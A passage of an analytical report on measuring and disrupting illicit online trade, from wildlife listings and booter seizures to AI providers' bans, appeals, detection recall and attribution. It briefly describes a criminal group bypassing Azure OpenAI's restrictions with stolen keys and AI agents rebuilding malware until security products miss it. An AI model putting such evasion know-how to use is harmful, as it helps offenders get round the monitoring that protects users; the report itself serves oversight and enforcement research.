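Imagine a marketplace that removes 200 of 1,000 illegal listings in one year and 400 listings in the next. Several different histories would produce the same increase:

| What happened in the second year | Illegal listings | Share removed | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
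| Detection improved | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Twice as many people sold wildlife | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1,600 |
| The same sellers posted everything twice | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Trade halved and detection improved | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |

The marketplace left 800 listings online in the first year, so the second year could be a success or a failure, depending on how many it left online. A drop in the number of listings found would be just as ambiguous, since sellers could be trading less or the marketplace could be searching less.

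The Coalition originally aimed to cut online wildlife trafficking by 80% by the end of 2020. That goal would have avoided this problem, but the Coalition later replaced it with separate targets for each company. In the Mongabay analysis, Allan said that measuring progress had proved nearly impossible and too expensive, and Simone Haysom of GI-TOC pointed out that the Coalition never had a baseline. The Coalition doesn't publish the new targets or its monthly figures for each company. In the Eco-Business article, Haysom said of the 63.3 million total, "You don't know what's been removed by who." If one or two companies account for most of the recent increase, readers can learn almost nothing about the other members from the total.

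### Estimating the number of sellers from repeated samples

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample indicates how much of the population the first one covered. This method is called capture-recapture, and researchers can apply it to online sellers by using their usernames as marks:

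N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of sellers in the two samples, m is the number who appear in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose researchers find 120 sellers in one week and 100 in the next, and 30 appear in both. The first sample then included 30% of the sellers in the second. If it also included 30% of all sellers, there are 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400 sellers in total.

The formula requires two independent random samples from a population that stays the same, which are rarely available for hidden populations. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) warns that arrests and hospital admissions, two common sources of data, are seldom random samples. The paper proposes a method that needs only one sample. Researchers ask participants about other members of the group and identify those members by coded phone numbers. This method could be used on wildlife traffickers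 only if they agreed to take part.

Yeo, McCrea and Roberts (2017), in *A novel application of mark-recapture to examine behaviour*, tried capture-recapture on eBay's UK site. They searched for antique ivory on eight consecutive Fridays in spring 2014. Each week two former law enforcement experts spent about eight hours examining a random selection of the results. They judged 7% to be elephant ivory, which came to between 42 and 67 items a week.

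Sellers come and go over eight weeks, so Yeo and colleagues used a more elaborate model that allows for arrivals and departures, and for some sellers being easier to find than others. In the best-fitting version, about 9% of sellers had a 54% chance of appearing in a given week's sample, and the rest had a 2% chance. They estimated 710 sellers in total, with a standard error of 1,125, and considered this too imprecise to support any conclusion.

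The simple formula would have given a lower total, but probably a badly wrong one. If there were 710 sellers in those proportions, all active in both weeks, each sample would contain about 47 sellers, about 19 would appear in both, and the formula would put the total at about 120. The same conspicuous sellers turn up each time, so the researchers appear to have seen most of the market when they have seen very little of it.

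Sellers who use code words are a worse problem. A listing that calls ivory "ox bone" won't appear in a search for "ivory", no matter how many times you run it.

Ban evasion can bias the estimate in the other direction. In the example with 400 sellers, suppose the marketplace bans ten of the 30 sellers who would have appeared in both samples, and they return under new usernames. Researchers would count them as new people, m would fall to 20, and the estimate would rise to 600. The number of sellers would seem to have grown by 50% after enforcement, although it hadn't changed. Researchers could link some of the new accounts to the old ones by matching phone numbers or photographs.

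In the ivory study, Yeo and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous group consisted of committed dealers, while the others were mostly people selling a single item, who may not have known the rules. They also argue that a change in relative numbers may be enough to judge enforcement, without knowing the total. Researchers could track the conspicuous dealers from year to year with much less uncertainty, provided the dealers didn't become better at hiding.

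### Reporting listings to see what happens

Outsiders can measure a platform's response to reports more directly. Avaaz's *Towards extinction* (2022) did this with the 129 Facebook posts mentioned earlier, which researchers had found in December 2021 by searching in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Wildlife specialists had confirmed that the posts met Avaaz's definition of potentially harmful trafficking content. After nine weeks, Facebook appeared to have removed 13% of them. The researchers then reported the rest with the ordinary reporting tool. A week later, 43% of the reported posts were gone, which left about half of the original 129 online.

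The 13% is a rough measure of what Facebook found without help, and it probably understates Facebook's recall. Posts that Facebook had removed within minutes or days were no longer there for Avaaz to find, so the sample consisted of posts that had already survived for a while. The 43%, on the other hand, may overstate the effect of reporting, because sellers sometimes delete an advert after a sale. A control group of similar posts that nobody reported would show how much difference the reports made:

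effect of reporting = share of reported posts removed − share of unreported posts removed

If 8% of unreported posts disappeared in the same week, reporting would account for 35 of the 43 percentage points.

A newer set of reports to platforms had much better results. IFAW's *2025 Annual Trusted Flagger Report* covers 118 listings that the charity reported to five platforms between March and December 2025. The platforms removed 87 of them, or 74%. Facebook removed all 48 it received, but the Dutch site Marktplaats reviewed 16 and kept them all, arguing that sellers had no duty to mention permits in their listings.

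Facebook may have improved since 2022, but the two tests differ too much to show it. EU law requires platforms to give IFAW's reports priority, and IFAW cited the relevant law in each one. To separate these explanations, researchers could take one set of posts, randomly assign each post to be reported by either an ordinary user or a trusted organisation, and compare the removal rates.

A platform can act on every report it receives and still be poor at detecting abuse. While Facebook was removing everything IFAW reported, GI-TOC's monitors found thousands of other wildlife adverts there.

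### Searching on a large scale

Researchers can also run their own searches without relying on what a company chooses to report. For the Philippine study mentioned earlier, Soriano-Redondo, Alwasiti and colleagues (2023), in *Online wildlife trade in species of conservation concern*, combined species names with trade words such as "price" and "sell". In 2021 they collected posts from Twitter, YouTube, Flickr and TikTok, as well as web pages through Google:

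| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected by the searches | 1,470,287 |
| Text contained a species name and a trade word | about 106,000 |
| Confirmed as trade by people | about 4,900 |

Fewer than one in 20 of the posts that passed the keyword filter were real adverts. Many of the others used a species name as a brand or place name, or discussed the trade as a conservation problem. A count based on keywords alone would have been about 20 times too high.

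Most of the 4,900 figure is an estimate. Soriano-Redondo and colleagues read a random 15% of the Google results and scaled up what they found to 4,546 adverts. Sampling error could put that number off by roughly 300 in either direction, which is small given that they didn't have to read the other 85%.

The main uncertainty is how many adverts are among the 1.36 million posts that the filter discarded. An advert that used a code word missing from the search list, or showed a bird without naming it, would have been discarded or never collected. Researchers could check by reading a random sample of the discarded posts, but they would need a large one. If they read 3,000 and found no adverts, the discarded posts could still plausibly contain about 1,400.

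The study also couldn't determine how much of the trade was illegal. None of the confirmed posts stated whether the plant or animal came from the wild. The study found 77 adverts for species in CITES Appendix I, which has the strictest rules on international trade, but some of those adverts could have been for lawful sales within one country.

A single search can estimate the level of trade but can't show a trend. Repeating it with the same terms would show changes in openly worded adverts, while updating the terms would catch newly disguised ones but make the years harder to compare. Researchers can do both by reporting one count from the original terms and another from the updated ones. GI-TOC (2026) has published a guide to this kind of structured, comparable monitoring.

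Outside monitors also have limited access to some platforms. Facebook's terms forbid automated collection, so the Philippine study covered only the Facebook pages that Google had indexed. According to Gray and Haysom, Facebook restricted outside software after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of up to 87 million users. The restrictions protect users' privacy, but they also force outside monitors to search largely by hand. Searches of more open sites have grown much larger. NYU Tandon's *How AI Is Tracking Illegal Wildlife Trade Hidden in Online Marketplaces* describes a system that has collected more than 11 million wildlife adverts.

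### Comparing with a platform that didn't change

A count that falls after a crackdown might have fallen anyway. One suggestion for Chinese ivory adverts was to compare them with jade adverts on the same sites. Researchers can also compare a platform that changed its enforcement with one that didn't.

Suppose marketplace A introduces an image classifier and marketplace B does not. Adverts on A fall from 1,000 to 600, while those on B fall from 500 to 450. B's 10% fall suggests that A would have had 900 adverts without the classifier, so the classifier seems to have prevented 300.

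That conclusion holds only if sellers didn't move from A to B. Suppose that 100 of B's 450 adverts came from sellers who had left A. Without them, B would have fallen to 350, a drop of 30%, and the same percentage drop would have left A with 700. The classifier therefore removed only 100 adverts from A, and all of those reappeared on B, so the total reduction was zero rather than 300.

The control should therefore be a platform that sellers can't easily move to, such as one in another language whose adverts had previously followed the same trend. Researchers should count adverts on the neighbouring sites separately to look for displacement. A marketplace could produce better evidence by introducing a classifier in randomly chosen countries first. Outsiders could then learn a lot from the launch dates and their own counts, even if the company kept the classifier's design secret.

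### What 832 banned accounts can show

AI providers have better records than outside wildlife monitors, but they mostly publish cases and totals. Guru and colleagues scored the largest published set of hacking cases with ARiES, Anthropic's risk score. They rated 33% of the accounts in the first half of the study year as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second half. If the two halves had similar numbers of accounts, that difference is too large to be explained by chance.

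Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents the change as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their selection of accounts could also have contributed, because they included only the banned accounts they knew enough about.

To see how, start with 1,000 low-risk offenders and 500 riskier ones. The provider catches 20% of each group and has enough detail on half of those it catches. Its sample contains 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones, a riskier share of 33%. Any one of these invented changes would raise that share to 56%:

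| Change in the second half | Low-risk accounts in sample | Riskier accounts in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier offenders increase from 500 to 1,280 | 100 | 128 |
| Low-risk offenders fall from 1,000 to 400 | 40 | 50 |
| The provider catches 51% of riskier offenders instead of 20% | 100 | about 128 |
| Only 20% of low-risk cases have enough detail, instead of 50% | 40 | 50 |

In the second row, misuse has fallen sharply because enforcement or something else has deterred the amateurs. A company that looked only at the share would conclude that the problem was getting worse.

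The score could also drift, because part of it depends on how much the model can help. As models improve, the same person making the same request could receive a higher score.

Guru and colleagues found some evidence that behaviour really changed. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to look for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account didn't change. This suggests a shift towards work inside compromised networks, but a detector that had become better at recognising that work would produce a similar pattern.

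Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity by keeping the old detector running alongside the new one. If the riskier share rose as much among accounts the old detector caught, better detection would be a less likely explanation. Anthropic could also rescore some early cases with the latest model and tools in mind, to see how far the score had drifted.

### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic also publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and reversals. Its figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025 can be set beside those for the first half of 2026, given at the start:

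| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9 | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 37 |

The number of bans fell in early 2025 and then rose steeply. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy when describing the count, but by January 2026 it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. This may be only a change of wording, or Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans, which could explain part of the rise.

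Appeals succeeded about three times as often in early 2026 as in late 2025. The bans may have become less accurate, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse them. The mix of bans may also have shifted toward kinds that honest users can more easily prove were mistaken.

Reversals understate the number of mistakes unless every wrongly banned user appeals and wins:

wrong bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

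If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed successfully in early 2026, 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If only 10% appealed and 80% of those succeeded, 525,000 were wrong, or 4.6%. The published figures fit both possibilities. A provider could narrow the range by having someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions review 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If 20 turned out to be wrong, the error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%.

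### What AI providers would have to publish

Outsiders can't search AI conversations as they search adverts, so they depend on providers for almost everything except their own tests. Five kinds of information would let them make useful estimates:

| To estimate | A provider would publish |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Results from reading a random sample of conversations, with the sample size and the definition of harm |
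| Recall | The share of test requests and outside tips that its monitoring had already caught, by broad type of misuse |
| Wrong bans | Results from reviewing a random sample of bans |
| Displacement | How many banned users return, how quickly, and how many also appear at other providers |
| Trends | Monthly counts beside total use, with the dates of changes to models, rules and detectors |

Prevalence is difficult to measure because misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 100 harmful conversations in 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The provider can improve its chances of finding some by reading more of the conversations that its classifier scored as slightly suspicious but did not flag.

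Suppose the classifier correctly flagged 95 harmful conversations, and reviewers read a random fifth of the 100,000 unflagged conversations that came closest to the threshold. If they found one harmful conversation, the whole group would contain about five, and recall would be about 95%. But one find is weak evidence, and the group could plausibly contain as many as 28, which would put recall at 77%. Any harmful conversations that looked entirely innocent to the classifier would fall outside this group and lower recall further.

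Outside tips provide another check. If partners identify 50 offending accounts and the provider has already caught 30 of them, its recall on those accounts is 60%. If it has caught 300 accounts in total, capture-recapture gives an estimate of 500 offending accounts. The true number is probably higher, because careless offenders are easier for both the provider and its partners to find, just as conspicuous ivory sellers appeared in sample after sample.

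Measuring displacement requires cooperation between companies. One provider can count only the returning users it recognises, because the rest look like new customers. Several providers could compare identifiers from banned accounts, such as payment details, and publish only the number of matches. Users who moved to open-weight models would still be missing from the count.

EU law already requires some disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its detection systems and the reports it receives from users, but covers only certain features of its chat app. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a report on the chat app probably misses much of the hacking. Broad reporting categories can also hide specific kinds of abuse. IFAW found that the EU's database of moderation decisions has no category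 for illegal wildlife trade, and platforms often record such removals only as breaches of their own terms.

### What should stay private

Some secrecy is justified. If a provider announced that it caught 90% of phishing but only 30% of another kind of misuse, offenders would know to concentrate on the second. Publishing exact thresholds and test requests would help them practice evading detection. Detailed figures on a rare type of case could also identify the people involved, including some who had done nothing wrong. To reduce misuse, GI-TOC left operational detail out of its monitoring guide, and the Coalition keeps its list of search terms private for a similar reason.

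The same reasoning doesn't apply to how many listings each company removed last year, since publishing those totals would hardly help illegal sellers. In the Mongabay analysis, an IFAW researcher gave a different reason for the Coalition's reluctance to single out companies: membership is voluntary, and the Coalition doesn't want "too much negativity". Raw totals could also make a company that searches harder look worse than a competitor that barely looks, because it may report more violations. Publishing how much each company searched and the results of random samples alongside the totals would make that less likely.

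For the sensitive figures, a provider could give independent auditors full access and let them publish broad ranges after a delay. The auditors would need to choose their own samples and tests, because the provider could otherwise leave out the kinds of misuse it detects worst. Gray and Haysom call for independent audits of Facebook, as well as access for qualified researchers. An AI provider's auditors would also have to protect users' conversations, and could do much of the work inside the company's systems without taking any text away.

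## Acting on networks, payments and whole markets

A seller can replace a deleted post in minutes and a banned account in a day, but it takes longer to replace a network of customers, a bank that accepts card payments, or a marketplace that buyers trust. Few controlled evaluations exist of measures against these targets in the wildlife trade, so most of the evidence comes from counterfeit goods, paid computer attacks and money laundering. Those trades also depend on finding paying customers, but they leave better records.

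### Removing linked groups together

In early 2021, Facebook and the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC tested near-real-time monitoring in the Philippines and Indonesia. TRAFFIC reported groups that sold prohibited wildlife, and Facebook removed them immediately. Facebook removed more than 1,953 groups between January and May, according to TRAFFIC (2021). TRAFFIC also flagged repeat offenders and groups that sellers had recreated after an earlier removal.

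TRAFFIC expected professional traffickers to come back, but argued that rebuilding a network each time is tedious and unprofitable, and that removals also put off casual buyers and sellers. That is plausible, but TRAFFIC gave no figures for how many groups returned or how many adverts remained. Three of the nine Jakarta groups described earlier had been running for at least five years by 2026, so they either survived the campaign or started around the same time.

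The advantage of removing groups together, rather than one by one, is that no group survives in which the seller can advertise replacements. Suppose a seller advertises in six groups of equal size. Facebook deletes each group once every six months, and each takes three months to regain its members at a steady pace. If surviving groups don't speed up the rebuilding, the seller loses a quarter of the audience on average, whether the six deletions fall on one day or are spread out. If invitations from surviving groups would halve the rebuilding time, spreading out the deletions would reduce the loss to an eighth.

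To gain that advantage, moderators first have to find out which groups belong together, for example from a shared phone number like the one that linked a Jakarta broker to six groups. They also risk deleting groups in which some members only keep or photograph birds.

### Cutting off card payments

When someone pays an online shop by card, the money goes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the shop's bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the role of the shop's bank in the sale of unlicensed medicines and counterfeit software. The sellers were organised into programs, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

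The researchers placed orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs over about two years. Their 429 successful orders went through 30 banks, five of which appeared only briefly. In 2011, members of the same team had reported that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam emails they studied. There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly take on such risky customers.

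A program could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but setting up a new banking relationship could take weeks. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With a six-month holdback, a program that took in $500,000 a month would have $300,000 withheld at any time, and it could lose all of that if the bank closed its account over a complaint.

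Brand owners used this weakness in four steps:

1. They bought a product from the shop.
2. They sent evidence of the purchase to the card network.
3. The network identified the shop's bank and demanded action.
4. The bank closed the account or risked a fine.

In all but a handful of cases, the account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues then looked at where each program's next order went. Their counts give these percentages:

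| Next order after an account went out of use | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed pharmacies to new banks, but their orders were no more likely to stop than when an account closed without a complaint. For software, the share of closed accounts with no later successful order was twice as high after a complaint, but that figure covers only 16 accounts. When an account closed near the end of the study, there was also less time for another order to succeed.

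The sellers provide better evidence of the software collapse. In late November 2011 one program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that the program was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all such programs had closed. One large manufacturer had complained about every program and then pursued each new account, so any bank that accepted these customers could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy trade was bigger and more profitable. The purchases ended in the summer of 2012, so the evidence for a lasting effect on software covers about eight months.

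The surviving sellers adapted in ways that resemble those of wildlife traders:

- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their banks, because only the brand's owner could complain.
- Pharmacies began to disguise their transactions as groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of pharmacy payments carried the wrong category in 2010, and nearly 70% did in the last two months of the study.
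- Some pharmacies demanded identity documents or prescriptions to keep out investigators. This also drove away buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders went through.

Lawful businesses bear some of the cost. Visa classed all online pharmacies as high-risk, and a payment company that serves high-risk merchants might charge 10% of each sale, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop.

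PayPal tried something similar against booters, which are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it slows down or goes offline. In June 2014, PayPal began restricting accounts that researchers had traced to 23 booters. The average account's lifespan fell from 7.8 days before the campaign to 3.1 days during it, and the share of time that booters were unable to take PayPal payments rose from about 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 closed. Others hid the link between their website and their PayPal account, or made customers request payment details manually.

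*Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, examined leaked records from a larger booter, vDOS, which earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in two years. The security news site Krebs on Security (2017) reported their finding that monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before PayPal acted and fell to just over $20,000. Only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The study had no comparison booter that kept PayPal, so other causes may have contributed, but revenue had been rising until PayPal acted and then roughly halved, which suggests that the action had an effect. vDOS probably remained profitable.

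This approach would be harder to use against the wildlife sellers described earlier. They take bank transfers or cash on delivery, so they don't need a merchant account, and a charity would have to persuade each seller's bank separately. The approach could work better against the companies that hold buyers' money until an animal arrives, because many sellers may use the same company.

### Seizing websites that sell attacks

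On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized the addresses of 11, nine of which it had also targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues had unusually good data on both waves for *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), because they worked with the police and hosted the warning page shown to visitors to the seized sites.

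Twenty-five of the 48 booters in the first wave came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically in just under two days. The operators had learned from the first seizure. The median time between registering a new address and reopening fell from eight hours to two, and the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

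Customers were slower to return. The reopened sites from the first wave had 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. If the researchers had measured only visits, the operation would have looked like a lasting success. They also counted attacks, using decoy servers, a security company's records and the totals that booters publish about themselves:

| Source of weekly attack counts | Before the first wave | After it | Fall linked to the seizures by the model |
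|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, attack type common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for the long-term trend and the time of year. The model estimates a coefficient, b, for the weeks after the seizures, and converts to a percentage as follows:

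change in attacks = e^b − 1

For the Hopscotch servers b was −0.499, which gives a fall of 39%, with a wide uncertainty range of about 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit. They put the overall fall at 20–40% and found it lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect.

Attacks recovered even though the old sites did not, because other booters took over. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, stayed open throughout, and small new ones appeared. A quarter of the visitors to the warning page had tried more than one seized site, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives.

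Earlier seizures had similarly brief effects. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) used traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers to study the FBI's seizure of 15 booters in December 2018, and found that attack traffic fell only temporarily. Worldwide, recorded attacks were down by about 32% for ten weeks. When police closed Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by about 21% for three weeks, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

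Two measures that made booters harder to find or less attractive did at least as well. In October 2016 the largest hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks stayed about 30% lower for 13 weeks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its apparent effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

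Police can also exploit displacement. After they seized the darknet market AlphaBay in 2017, many users moved to its rival Hansa, which Dutch police were already secretly running. For the 2022 operation, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that showed warnings to people who registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but were mostly inactive after about a week. Both operations show that customers look for a substitute quickly, but not how much trade the traps prevented. Police-run markets also raise questions about entrapment.

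### Closing the market that guarantees the deals

Huione Guarantee was a Telegram market that connected fraudsters in Southeast Asia with sellers of criminal services. Lawfare's *Telegram Is Cooperating With Authorities, for Now* describes how the market vetted merchants, held money until both sides had done their part, and used bots to monitor deals. These safeguards make a market hard to replace, because anonymous criminals have little other reason to trust each other.

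In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate Huione Group, the Cambodian parent company of a market on Telegram, a major money-laundering concern. Telegram then banned thousands of the market's channels, and Huione announced that the market was closing. RUSI, a British security think tank, considers this closer to a rebranding than a closure, because Huione encouraged merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, another market, in which it owned a 30% stake.

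Merchants were paid mainly in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, whose transfers are public, so analysts could track the move in a way that isn't possible with ivory sellers. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Tudou's daily incoming volume rose nearly 70-fold after the announcement. Former Huione vendors were using the same cryptocurrency wallets there, so this was displacement rather than new criminals filling a gap.

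Two companies that sell blockchain analysis disagree about how much business remained at Huione after the ban. TRM Labs put Huione's volume at about half its 2024 peak, while Elliptic found that incoming payments had fallen almost to zero, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. They may have counted different wallets or different weeks. Elliptic also found that by late June, within six weeks of the ban, Tudou's incoming payments had matched Huione's earlier volume, so by that measure the trade had almost fully recovered.

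Cambodia's central bank later revoked the licence of Huione Pay, the group's payment company, which had handled at least $103 billion in USDT. A payment company is harder to rebuild than a set of Telegram channels, though merchants who had already moved may not have needed it. Depositors, who still did, had rushed to withdraw their money earlier that month, and the company had frozen withdrawals, according to ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down*.

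### Tracing many AI accounts to one organisation

Attribution is an AI provider's closest equivalent to removing a network. It means working out which accounts belong to the same people and, if possible, who those people are. Investigators can then ban the accounts together and recognise the group when it returns. Anthropic gives the groups it tracks what appear to be permanent labels, such as GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage operation.

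Groups can reveal themselves through their targets and habits, as well as through more obvious clues such as shared payment cards and connections. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mentioned earlier used different tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one operation because they followed the same sequence, from collecting stolen passwords to extortion. One of them had also left a server address and several access tokens exposed.

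Technical skill used to be another clue, because only some groups could carry out difficult attacks. Anthropic now considers it unreliable, since AI lets individuals do what once required a team. Investigators therefore have to rely more on a group's goals and the services it uses.

Mistakes can accumulate when investigators link accounts in a chain. If they connect ten accounts, each to the next, and each of the nine links is 95% likely to be right, the whole chain is right only 63% of the time (0.95^9), assuming the links are independent. A provider that banned the whole chain would often ban someone who merely shared an office network or a freelance developer with an offender. Requiring two different kinds of evidence for each link would reduce that risk, but would also leave more of the offender's accounts open.

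### Sharing findings between companies

Companies often see different parts of one operation. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the Russian group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach the devices of particular guests, including Ukrainian officials. Anthropic was able to add how the group had used Claude to build its tools and organise what it stole. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

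Some shared information goes out of date quickly. Security companies commonly exchange signatures, which are patterns that identify a known piece of malicious software. The Russian group had AI agents test its software against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected, so a signature may be useless by the time another company receives it. Details of a payment account, a supplier or a reseller should stay useful for longer, because software can't automatically replace these in minutes.

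A simple calculation shows what AI companies could gain from sharing, and what users could lose. Suppose a fraudster has accounts with three providers, and each has a 30% chance of detecting the fraud in a given month. Without sharing, the fraudster has a 30% chance of losing any particular account. If all three ban anyone whom one of them catches, that rises to 66%:

1 − (1 − 0.30)^3 = 66%

Mistakes spread further when providers automatically copy each other's bans. If three providers did this, and each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly banning an honest user, that user's risk of losing all three services would be about 0.3%. Companies can limit this by treating a shared report as a reason to investigate, and by telling each other when an appeal succeeds. They also have to decide how much personal data to share with competitors.

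### Action against AI resellers

Resellers resemble the spam trade more than any other part of AI misuse does, because many users depend on them and they need a way to take payment. A provider could copy the brand owners' method by buying access from a reseller, sending a distinctive harmless message and checking which account it comes from. It could then ban that account and any linked ones, and report the reseller to its payment company.

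The spam cases suggest that resellers would respond by vetting customers to keep investigators out, spreading each customer's messages over several accounts and describing their business as something else. Each change would have a drawback, as vetting did for the pharmacies whose buyers refused to send identity documents. The software case suggests that pursuing resellers one at a time would mainly move customers from one to the next.

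A provider could require a deposit for very heavy use, similar to a bank's holdback, and keep it after a proven violation. If a reseller had to deposit $500 on each of 5,000 accounts, banning them all would cost it $2.5 million. The deposit would also tie up money that an honest start-up needs, and resellers who use stolen access would lose nothing, because the deposit would belong to the victim.

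Microsoft sued a group of that kind in a federal court in Virginia, which unsealed the complaint in January 2025. The complaint accused the group of using access keys stolen from paying customers to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft said the group altered what the service could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the group's business. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the seizure had caused some members to blame one another.

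Those recriminations suggest that the lawsuit damaged trust inside the group. They don't show how much stolen access other people were selling a few months later, and judging by the booter cases, a determined operator could probably open a new site within days. Naming people may have a longer effect, since a new web address doesn't restore their anonymity, but it matters less to those whose own government won't act against them. The lawsuit put few honest users at risk, and some of those were victims whose keys the group had stolen.

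### What remains once a model can be downloaded

A chokepoint is a service that many offenders depend on and few suppliers provide. Several exist for misuse of a model that runs on its developer's computers, but downloading a model removes most of them:

| What the offender needs | With a provider's model | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The provider can block requests and ban accounts | Nobody can withdraw it |
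| A way to pay, or a reseller | Card networks, providers and courts can intervene | Usually unnecessary |
| Computing power | The provider supplies it | A rental company can intervene, unless the offender owns the hardware |
| Victims, and a way to collect their money | Email services, social networks and banks can intervene | The same |

A website that hosts models could remove a model modified for crime. This would make the model harder for newcomers to find, much as closing the hacking forum's booter section made booters harder to find, but people who already had the model could keep using and sharing it. Companies that rent out computing power have many competitors and may not see what a customer's model is doing.

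The last row matters most for fraud, because pressure on money-laundering services such as those sold on Huione Guarantee works the same way whichever model wrote the messages. The quick move to Tudou suggests that authorities would have to act against several such markets, and the companies that process their payments, at nearly the same time. Someone planning violence alone with a model's help may never need such a service, and the remaining obstacles for that person are outside the AI industry, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

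### Comparing the designs

The evidence for these designs isn't on a common scale. Researchers counted attacks in one case, revenue in another and reopened accounts in a third, and some measures have no published follow-up. The first row gives the Twitter bans described earlier as a baseline:

| Design | Evidence of lasting effect | Usual adaptation | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass bans of individual accounts | Buyers paid ten times as much per working account; most of the increase was gone in two weeks | Register or buy new accounts | Wrongful bans |
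| Removing linked wildlife groups | Number removed is known, effect on trade is not | Recreate the groups | Lawful members lose their groups |
| Card-payment complaints against every seller | Counterfeit software sales collapsed, with about eight months of follow-up | Drop the complaining brand, disguise payments | Higher fees and stricter checks for lawful high-risk shops |
| Card-payment complaints against some sellers | Pharmacies changed banks, but orders were no more likely to stop | Use several banks, disguise payments | The same |
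| Closing booters' PayPal accounts | One large booter's revenue halved | Replace accounts, accept Bitcoin | Some honest accounts may be frozen |
| Seizing booter websites | At most 20–40% fewer attacks for up to six weeks; no clear effect the second time | Reopen at a new address; customers use other booters | Low |
| Warning adverts to booter customers | Growth in attacks on Britain stopped for about six months, while the adverts ran | Customers return when the adverts stop | Very low |
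| Banning a criminal market's channels | Volume at an affiliated market matched the old level within six weeks | Move together, keeping the same wallets | Low for the channel ban; depositors suffered when the payment company failed |
| Banning all of an organisation's AI accounts | Operators regained access within days in one case | Reserve accounts, resellers, new identities | People wrongly linked to the group lose access |
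| Sharing findings between AI companies | No measurement | Change tools, use companies outside the arrangement | Less privacy, and one mistake can affect several services |
| Suing sellers of stolen AI access | Disruption within one group, no later count | Open a new site or switch to another seller | Low |
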